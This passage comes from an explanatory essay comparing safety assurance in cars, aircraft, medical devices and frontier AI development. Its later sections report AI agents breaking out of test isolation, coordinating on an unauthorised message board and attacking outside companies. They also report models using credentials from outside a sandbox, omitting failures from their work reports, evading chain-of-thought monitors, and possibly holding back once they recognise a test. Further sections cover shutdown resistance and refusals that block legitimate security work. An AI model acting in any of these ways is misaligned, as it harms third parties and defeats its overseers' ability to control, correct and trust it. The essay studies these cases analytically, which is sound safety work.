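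Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. A carmaker would also need evidence from test tracks and public roads, where cameras get dirty and pedestrians change direction. SMIRK's safety case was large even though its function is very limited.

### What changes in an aircraft

Aircraft software normally has to comply with DO-178C, a standard that relies heavily on traceability. Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code to a requirement, so that no code lacks a purpose. At the strictest level, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

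These checks reveal little about a neural network. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter serves. Testing the code also helps little, because the same few operations process every image. A single photograph can run nearly all of the code without showing whether the network recognises children.

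The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance, in which engineers provide evidence about the data, the training and how well the model performs on new inputs. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's early guidance, which covered Level 1 applications, where AI assists a person. A camera that helps pilots find the runway would be an example. In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to Level 2, where people and AI work as a team, and in November 2025 it began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI.

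SAE International and EUROCAE, industry bodies that produce many of aviation's technical standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain AI. The document, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft in 2025. It deals mainly with models that stop learning before they enter service. Without a recognised standard, a company has to agree with the aviation authority, project by project, on what evidence is enough for certification.

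### What changes in a medical device

Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. Under ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks, the company must identify how the software could harm patients, estimate how serious and likely each harm is, and reduce the risks. It can then weigh any remaining risk against the medical benefit.

This makes the intended use very important. If the software misses one stroke in ten but doctors still read every scan promptly, it may do a lot of good by moving the other nine patients to the front of the queue. If the hospital uses it to decide which scans can wait until morning, the same error rate could be unacceptable. A doctor who comes to trust the software may also read an unflagged scan less carefully. An engineer therefore has to understand both how often the model is right and how doctors will use the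 result.

IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. Engineers assign software to one of three classes, depending on whether its failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. They must assume that the software will fail, but safeguards outside the software can put it in a lower class. The standard predates the current use of machine learning and has no detailed rules for training data.

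The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in dealing with models that change. A significant change to a device can require a new submission, which discourages a company from retraining its model even when it has better data. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

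The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. Its protocol could specify where the images will come from, who will label them, and that the new model must do at least as well as the old one for every age group on a separate set of scans. The company can release the new model without another submission if it passes, but has to keep the old version if the new one fails for patients over 80, for example. Adding brain tumour detection would generally require a new review, because it changes what the device is for.

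### Why the grades do not convert

Each industry applies stricter methods where failure would do more harm, but each has its own grades.

| Product | Grades, from least to most strict | What the grade mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Process plant | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How reliably the safety function must work |
| Car | ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity, exposure and how well people can control the danger |
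| Aircraft | DAL E to DAL A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it |
| Medical software | Class A to class C | The worst injury that the software could contribute to |

ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level and DAL for development assurance level. If a fault could cause either of SMIRK's hazards, engineers following ISO 26262 rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, with 3 for dangers that drivers can hardly ever control. Ratings that add up to 7 give ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

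A missed pedestrian might rate 3 for severity and 3 for exposure, but only 1 for controllability because an attentive driver can brake. The total is 7, or ASIL A. Ghost braking might rate 2 for severity, 4 for exposure because there is often a car behind, and 3 for controllability. The total is 9, or ASIL C. The less severe hazard gets the stricter grade because the driver can do little about it.

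Converting that C into an aircraft's DAL would require redoing the analysis. Aircraft engineers start with the effect of the failure. They don't rate controllability separately, but when they judge the effect, they consider how well the crew could cope. A plant's SIL depends on the other protection available. If the company removed the relief valve from the pressure vessel, the trip would need SIL 4 instead of SIL 2, even though a burst would be no worse.

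Specialists from several industries have tried to compare the grades. "Criticality Categories across Safety Standards in Different Domains" (2012), by Jean-Paul Blanquart and colleagues, covers aviation, cars and railways among others. Engineers also use rough conversion tables, in which ASIL D usually corresponds to SIL 3. These tables can help a newcomer judge how serious a grade is, but they cannot show that a component meets another industry's standard, because the grade also determines which documents, tests and reviews the developers must complete.

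An engineer changing industries would have to relearn much more than the grades. A car engineer who moved into aviation could no longer treat stopping as a safe response. A car with a faulty camera can pull over, but an aircraft has to stay in the air until it reaches a runway. In medical devices, the same engineer would have to learn to read clinical studies and weigh harm against benefit. A medical engineer who moved into cars might have to get used to much tighter time limits, since SMIRK has a tenth of a second for each image. The grades themselves are easy to confuse, because A is the strictest for aircraft and the least strict for cars and medical software.

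### Are safety engineers already one profession?

Engineers who use different standards could still belong to one profession if they share enough knowledge. Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed people who work on safety-critical systems for *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018). In the summer of 2017, 124 people answered at least part of the online questionnaire, and 93 completed it.

Respondents could choose more than one background, and 49 chose computer science, 31 electrical or electronic engineering, 23 safety science, and 22 mechanical or aerospace engineering. Aerospace was the most common industry, with 54 people, followed by cars and other transport with 51. Thirty worked on industrial processes and 24 on healthcare. On average they selected more than two industries each, so many probably found some of their knowledge useful in more than one industry.

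The best evidence that the respondents shared knowledge is that many knew the same methods. Ninety of the 124 knew failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each component could fail and what would happen next. Seventy-eight knew fault trees, and 59 knew hazard and operability studies or similar methods. Their knowledge of standards was more divided. Seventy knew general standards such as IEC 61508, 47 knew those for cars, and 47 knew those for aircraft. Only three mentioned standards for medical devices, but the questionnaire had not listed these as an option, so the true number was probably higher.

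In Abbott's terms, though, the respondents' jurisdiction in the workplace was weak. Only half described themselves as safety practitioners, and many of the others were systems or software engineers. Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked whether respondents' employers clearly defined the role of a safety practitioner; 56 said yes and 30 said no. A few liked the freedom of an undefined role, but more complained of unclear responsibilities and too little authority.

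Gleirscher and Nyokabi conclude that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and on memory of earlier projects. Of 97 survey respondents, 89 placed a high or very high value on experience from safety-related projects, and 80 of 95 said the same of expert opinion. Only 16 of 96 put that much value on recommendations from management. However, the questionnaire did not offer calculations or test results as answers, so it cannot show that engineers rely on judgment more than on these.

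The importance of experience can work against a single profession, because an engineer who knows which sensors failed in a company's last three cars may have little to offer a maker of insulin pumps. Relying on experience also makes it harder to tell which of the profession's methods work. Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite John McDermid and Andrew Rae, who asked in 2014 how systems had become so safe when engineers' techniques were inadequate and often badly applied, and who found no satisfactory explanation.

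Of the 79 respondents who gave an opinion on applications that use AI or machine learning, 48 thought the available standards and methods were inadequate and only eight thought they were adequate. The survey predates AMLAS, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, so the answers might be different now.

Gleirscher and Nyokabi recruited volunteers for their survey through professional groups on LinkedIn, mailing lists, social media and personal invitations. They estimate that there are 100 to 1,000 times as many safety practitioners as people in their sample, and warn against confident general conclusions. People who join an online safety group probably already feel they have something in common with its other members, so the survey may make the field look more united than it is. Some respondents complained that the questions were hard to answer because industries use different terms.

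### Who understands the whole detector?

In *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues in Sweden studied how car companies divide this work. They wanted to interview people with experience of perception software, data science, machine learning, requirements and safety. They were sure they would not find one person with all these qualifications, so they decided to interview groups. Nineteen people from five companies took part in seven sessions, two of which ended up with a single participant.

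The researchers assumed from the start, rather than found, that nobody would have all the skills, but the list of participants is consistent with that assumption. Only one of the 19 had "safety" in their job title, and the researchers interviewed that person individually. The machine-learning engineers took part in other sessions, alongside product owners, testers and software developers.

The companies' main difficulty was passing requirements from one specialist to the next. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same interviews, in which one participant gave the example of a car that must not hit an object more than once in a billion hours. To show this by driving, with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about three billion hours without a collision. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would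 take 34 years.

Engineers therefore break such a goal into requirements for each part of the system. Interviewees could often work out roughly how accurate the whole system had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images. Labels can also be ambiguous. When a car is changing lanes, one person may label it as being in the left lane and another in the right. A safety engineer who tested only the finished network might notice that it handled lane changes badly without learning why.

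One interviewee thought it was impossible to write down everything an autonomous car should do, so companies would have to start with rough requirements and discover the rest by testing. At the Darlington nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator accepted the shutdown software only after analysts had compared it with a complete description of its behaviour.

For a smaller study, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people, most of whom worked on cars or telecommunications. Five said that the safety standards their companies used did not give suitable guidance on machine learning. One of them explained that ISO 26262 gives no failure rates for software, a limitation it shares with IEC 61508. Another wanted to know how many of the training images should show darkness, rain or snow.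 The same person could not examine one model properly because the supplier would not reveal how it worked, a problem that more training in machine learning would not have solved.

Companies often add a conventional monitor that can overrule the model. One interviewee objected that this shifts responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when safety should depend on both. Another pointed out that a second check also rejects some correct detections, as SMIRK's safety cage can.

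The most recent of these studies, Saeeda and Abraham's *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), suggests that safety evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 16 engineers, managers and researchers they interviewed between March and June 2025 described companies that changed models and sensors faster than they updated the requirements and tests. For example, a new camera with a wider view may require recalibrating the software that combines its images with radar data. If nobody does this, the old test results no longer apply to the car. Saeeda and Abraham did not measure how often such gaps affect cars on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 was only a few months old at the time, so the interviews cannot show whether it helps.

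### What the engineer must know, what counts as evidence, and who checks

The engineer needs to know how the product works and the conditions in which it will be used, such as a dark road with pedestrians or a busy night shift in a hospital. They also need to know the industry's standards and enough machine learning to question the data and interpret error rates. Few people are likely to know all of this well, so companies rely on teams. Somebody on the team still has to notice when the data specialist's labels don't support the safety engineer's argument that the product is safe.

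As with a shutdown system, the evidence links each hazard to a requirement, to the data and to test results. With AI, more depends on the data and on testing the model with examples that its developers have not used. The evidence also has to show how the whole product behaves, because a model's score can be misleading on its own. Medical companies may need clinical studies as well. This evidence does not give a failure probability as well founded as the one for a valve.

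For cars, ISO 26262 calls for reviewers who are independent of the developers, with more independence for the stricter grades. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, while in Europe a public authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it enters service, but they delegate much of the detailed checking to qualified people at the manufacturers. The FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. In the European Union, government-designated private organisations do this for all but the lowest-risk devices.

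## What does safety work on frontier AI models involve?

Engineers can specify the roads and weather in which a car's pedestrian detector must work, but the developer of a frontier model cannot list all its uses in advance. The same model might draft a lease and search a bank's software for security flaws. The large laboratories therefore start with the worst things that people could do with a model, or that it might do without anyone asking. They publish frameworks that define which abilities would be dangerous enough to need extra protection. When they release a model, they report their tests in a document called a system card.

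OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version called Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers each step of the safety work, from threat models to safeguards. Several outside organisations also tested the models.

### From threat model to threshold

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two threat models that OpenAI wrote for AI models that help with AI research. In one, the model corrupts the research by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading the researchers about an experiment. Each contribution might look like ordinary work, and the damage would appear only in later models. In the other, a research agent gets hold of passwords or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs without permission.

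OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous abilities. The table shortens the wording of the April 2025 version.

| Ability | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes a bottleneck to attacks, for example by automating the search for usable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack on them from a general goal | Critical |
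| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | High |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months | High |

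Under that version, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company.

### What the tests found

OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Sol, the cheaper model, succeeded in 50.5 per cent, so it needed almost the same protection. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is fair only if the newer models had not seen descriptions of those flaws in training.

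The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. These results are consistent with the Critical rating, which refers to many well-protected systems rather than all of them, but the rating depends heavily on how "many" is interpreted. Mowshowitz points out that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's browser test showed a large one.

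The biology results were even harder to reconcile. OpenAI's tests showed a slight decline at the High level and a small net improvement at the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside tester, found that the model had improved at some tasks and got worse at others. Two leading experts thought it was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. The testers may instead have measured different skills, and the published scores don't show which explanation is right.

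OpenAI used five tests for self-improvement. In one, the model receives code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause. Another measures how far the model can shorten the training of a small language model. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold, but Sol did not. Outsiders could not easily repeat all of this work because one test uses OpenAI's private research code and another uses its own chips.

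### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI made all three decisions itself. The outside testers, who also included Britain's AI Security Institute, supplied results but had no vote. Under the 2025 framework, a group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior managers decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. By contrast, at least one assessor of a plant's trip must come from outside the design team, though not necessarily from outside the company.

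A developer can also act before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of new results. Plant engineers follow a similar principle when they give a protective device no credit in their calculations without evidence that it works.

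Anthropic's equivalent decisions are just as open to dispute. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to its judgement on whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and cites an estimated acceleration of about 1.9 times from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The definitions also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to replace a vague definition. However, a plant's owner can choose how often it will accept a burst vessel but cannot redefine SIL 2 when a trip falls short of it.

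### Safeguards, release and monitoring

OpenAI made both models refuse more of the riskiest cyber requests. The refusals also block some legitimate research, and Infobae reports that OpenAI admitted the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a small group it had approved separately.

Anthropic handles the same trade-off by releasing one model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55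 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are equally robust, but the drop in blocks is not proof of this, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

Red teaming tests whether the safeguards hold. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse. The models were also more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent asked to run ten checks might say it had finished without mentioning that two of them would not start. OpenAI released the models while it was still investigating the cause.

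OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them, to catch problems that testing misses. It did this before expanding its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its coding tool. Monitors can use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did, though Mowshowitz notes that monitors could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts if they saw both the reasoning and the actions.

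Simulation can help to predict behaviour before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company ran the model on more than 54,000 internal tasks. Even if the company had seen no serious misbehaviour in those tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 54,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 56 in every million tasks, so monitoring would still be necessary after release.

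### When the model recognises the test

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in a simulation as it would in real work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic has the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit in which an investigator studied signals inside Mythos 5.2 and a judge scored each transcript. The model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

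The 43 per cent doesn't show that the model behaved better because it was in a test. The model might have taken a fictional emergency less seriously and behaved worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which readers would need to correct the other results. Researchers can sometimes suppress the signals of recognition and see whether the behaviour changes, but they cannot be sure they have found them all.

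### Five kinds of work

A system card draws on people with very different training.

| Kind of work | What the specialist must know | Common ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Machine learning and experimental design | A doctorate, a fellowship or published experiments |
| Evaluation engineering | Software engineering, statistics, and how to run many agents in a controlled environment | Software or research engineering, contributions to open-source tests |
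| Misuse safeguards | Classifiers, error rates, and how abusers adapt | Work on fraud, spam or content moderation |
| Security | Isolation, access control and the detection of intruders | Infrastructure security or penetration testing |
| Biological or cyber expertise | Which steps of a real attack are difficult, and what help would make them easier | Laboratory science and biosecurity, or research on software flaws |

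These specialists depend on each other. An evaluation engineer might build a reliable test of whether a model answers questions about viruses correctly. A virologist could point out that every answer is in an undergraduate textbook, and that the difficulty lies in practical skills the test doesn't measure. The virologist, in turn, may not know that rewording the questions could change the score by ten points.

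People who want to do alignment research often start with a fellowship. MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London, pairs participants with experienced researchers for about three months. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds several months of research under a mentor at the company. ARENA, a shorter course in London, teaches the engineering skills the research requires and publishes its materials for free.

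A research portfolio can matter as much as a degree. A useful first project might repeat a published experiment on a different model, release the code and explain any difference in the results. Portfolios let employers judge applicants' work directly, but they also favour people with spare time and enough money for computing. Security specialists can build a similar record by finding flaws and reporting them responsibly. Virologists can't safely publish dangerous protocols to demonstrate their skill, so employers in that field rely more on academic careers and references.

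None of these routes normally includes hazard analysis or functional safety. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the laboratories needed people who knew both.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later allowed two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, to investigate on its premises for a total of six days.

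METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack. The report, which Redwood Research also published, covers events from 26 June to 13 July.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured. The incidents at the two companies shared three kinds of failure.

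- **Isolation:** the test environments did not keep the agents away from real systems. At OpenAI, they did not keep the agents away from each other either.
- **Authorisation:** the agents acted against organisations that had never agreed to take part.
- **Oversight:** the companies did not stop the activity in time. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

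OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and closer monitoring among the new protections for GPT-6 Astra. In its account of preparing for the model's September release, OpenAI also described monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. By the release, this monitoring covered all use of the model with tools.

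The company also changed its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it looks for messages from other agents or acts on them. These address authorisation more directly than a test of hacking skill does. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, had already taken part in a serious attack on a real company, even though OpenAI had rated it only High in cybersecurity, below the Critical threshold.

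### Alignment, security or systems engineering?

The case for calling the attack an alignment failure rests mainly on what the agents were trying to do. METR concluded that their actions seemed aimed mostly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles the CoastRunners boat, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, except that the agents' pursuit of a score harmed another company. The environment made the attack possible but not inevitable, since hundreds of agents did not join in and at least one declined because it considered the activity malicious.

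Anthropic's later tests also suggest that a model's own tendencies matter. Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 tasks in an enclosed software environment (a sandbox) that it had deliberately weakened. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Some of the improvement could come from the newer models being better at recognising tests.

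Anthropic appears to have treated its own incidents as evidence about alignment. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. After the incidents, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the risk as low.

A security engineer could fairly say that the agents' motives did not matter and that the failure was to treat the agents as trusted software. People who study malicious software assume that it will try to spread, and they build their laboratories to contain it. On this view, a company that tests a model's ability to attack computers should likewise assume that the model might attack the wrong ones, and the stricter isolation was the main repair.

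For a systems engineer, the most important evidence is how the failures combined. The agents had a goal that rewarded attacks, a route to real systems, and supervisors who did not notice in time. The message board resembles a common-cause failure because it connected hundreds of supposedly separate tests, so one agent's bad idea could spread to the rest. Anthropic's description of its own tests as misconfigured also fits this reading. Engineers doing a hazard analysis of the test environment could have started with "agent reaches a real system" and asked which barriers would still work if the first one failed.

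Proper isolation would have been enough to protect Hugging Face whatever the agents tried to do, so the evidence for an engineering failure is strong. But isolation is mainly practical in tests. A customer who asks an agent to book flights or update a website has to give it access to real systems, and then much more depends on whether it stays within its instructions. The alignment failure may therefore have mattered less in July than it would in a product.

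According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further and find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Until somebody does this work, the alignment explanation describes the agents' behaviour better than it explains the cause.

### Could an agent resist its off switch?

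A monitoring system like Control Room is useful only if the company can stop the agent. Long before the incidents, alignment researchers had worried in theory that an agent might resist being stopped. An agent usually cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so it may have a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if it is shut down. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the off button, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that simply maximises points will disable it.

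Awarding the agent points for being shut down can stop it from resisting, but the right award depends on how much the task is worth. With an award of 8, leaving the button alone is worth 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 points, and the agent no longer resists. But if the next task is worth 100 points, leaving the button alone is worth only 81.6, while disabling it gives 99. If the task is worth 5, the agent would do better to get itself switched off and collect the 8 points.

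In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues examined how to design an agent that doesn't resist being shut down. The agent could receive a reward for shutting down that always equals what it would have earned by continuing. It would then gain nothing by interfering with its shutdown button, but it would also have no reason to repair the button if it broke, or to make sure that any programs it creates will shut down when the button is pressed.

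In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and will stop only the bad action, waiting for the owner is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the agent becomes certain, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

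It is unclear how well these models describe today's chatbots, which do not have an explicit score for every outcome. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models, including OpenAI's o3, had interfered with a shutdown procedure to finish a set of exercises. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and the resistance disappeared when they specified that shutdown took priority. Palisade still saw some resistance after clarifying its own instructions. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model can give too much weight to finishing a task without having a stable goal of staying on.

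The pressure trip in a chemical plant and an AI off switch both have to work when the normal controls have failed, so each should be independent of what it stops, and people have to test it. Engineers can apply these lessons directly by keeping the off switch and its permissions out of the agent's reach. If the system that decides when to use the switch is a similar AI model, it may miss the same problems as the agent, just as the same dirt can clog two valves.

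But the two can fail in different ways. A model might behave better during a test if it recognises the test, which a seized valve cannot do. The plant's 0.0044 failure probability was also calculated on the assumption that failures occur at random, but an agent that resisted shutdown would look for a weakness in the design and might find the same one every time. Closing the valve makes the vessel safe, but switching off an agent does not recall the messages it has sent or delete the copies it has made. The theory covers the agent's incentives, which industrial standards have never had to address, but it gives much less guidance on who should watch the agent and how quickly they must act.

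### What the engineer must know, what counts as evidence, and who checks

An engineer in this field needs to understand how language models learn and how to design experiments that could disprove their own hypotheses. Other skills depend on the job. Building filters takes much the same knowledge as protecting players of online games, while running cyber tests takes security skills and, after July 2026, some ability to analyse the hazards of the test itself. Somebody on the team also has to notice when a colleague's result does not support the conclusion in the system card, just as somebody at a car company has to notice when a result does not support a colleague's conclusion.

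The evidence consists mainly of capability evaluations, red teaming, studies of the model's tendencies, and monitoring. Developers use it to reach conclusions stated in words rather than as a failure probability. Anthropic, for example, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely" and supports this with several weaker claims in a form close to a safety case. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. OpenAI (2026) added new alignment results to the GPT-6 Astra card less than three weeks after release because it had updated some of the tests.

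The developer does most of the checking and decides whether to release the model. Outside testers see more than the public does, but they depend on the developer for access, whereas official air accident investigators have a legal right to the evidence. Even the Hugging Face investigators worked from material that OpenAI could redact, although they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they noted.

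Other organisations can test a model after release without the developer's help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a comparison by the company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated for a better score in 0.8 per cent of attempts, the lowest rate of any model compared. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It can test only models that people outside the developer can use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

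## Do assurance methods carry over from one setting to another?

Frontier laboratories now defend the safety of their models with arguments that resemble safety cases, which engineers developed for nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. Researchers have also suggested that technology companies use hazard analyses from aerospace. Safety engineers and AI researchers have useful knowledge in common if these methods still work when applied to AI, but less than their shared vocabulary suggests if only the names carry over.

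### One robot in two buildings

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two ways of judging safety. Downstream safety concerns a product in its context of use, such as a driverless car on particular roads, while upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do wherever people use it. All three authors work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, so their background is in downstream safety.

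Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply and take great care over its control software. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, so the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone approaches and switch it on again only from a safe distance. Engineers need to know where the robot will work, as well as how it works, to choose between these protections.

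This table simplifies their comparison.

| | Downstream safety | Upstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main way of thinking | Trace how faults lead to failures and harm | Measure what the model can do and improve it as it develops |
| How people find risks | Look for hazards where the product will operate | Ask what each capability could do to society |
| Main protections | Backups, varied designs and carefully built critical parts | Testing, red teaming, monitoring and filters |
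| Lesson for the other side | Judge risk in context, and don't rely on a single protection | Understand the model's capabilities, and keep testing as they change |

Downstream engineers sometimes have to work without knowing the context. For example, carmakers may assess a part before they know which vehicle it will go into, and ISO 26262 has a procedure for this. McDermid and colleagues find it difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a rear axle or a single wheel. If the motor stopped suddenly, a car with one motor on the axle would merely slow down, but a car with a motor at each wheel might pull to the side. Analysing all the possible arrangements is harder than analysing one real design, and a frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

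Evidence from one product can also mislead when a company applies it to another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner by pointing to the subsystem's success in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of safety by using known weaknesses of AI models as prompts in a hazard analysis, much as a HAZOP uses guide words. Given the prompt "distributional shift", for example, engineers would ask whether a car trained in France could misread German road signs or choose a dangerous path in Britain. Model developers would supply the list of weaknesses, and product engineers would work out how each could affect their own product. They acknowledge that the proposal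 is still speculative, but it gives each group the work it understands.

Some dangers, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon, are not specific to any one product. McDermid and colleagues would leave such risks to national AI regulators and leave the use of models on ships, for example, to shipping authorities.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. Suppose a nursery must show that its hot tap will not scald the children.

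- **Scope:** the tap is in a washroom for children aged two to five. It has a valve that mixes hot and cold water, and a plumber services it every year.
- **Objective:** the water never stays above 43°C for more than a few seconds.
- **Argument:** the water can get too hot only if the valve mixes it wrongly or the cold supply fails. The valve mixes correctly, and it shuts off the tap if the cold supply fails.
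- **Evidence:** the nursery has a month of daily temperature readings and the plumber's service record.

The temperature readings show that the nursery's valve works on ordinary days. But nobody has tested whether the tap shuts off when the cold supply is cut, so half of the safety argument has no evidence. The good readings might have looked reassuring on their own, and the gap becomes obvious only when somebody writes down what they are supposed to prove. If the nursery starts to take babies, whose skin burns more easily, it will need a new safety case.

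Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main goal goes at the top, the smaller goals that support it go below, and the evidence goes at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another notation, which uses claims instead of goals and places an argument between each claim and its evidence.

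### The same form for a frontier model

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to catastrophic risks from AI. They propose six steps, modelled on older kinds of safety analysis:

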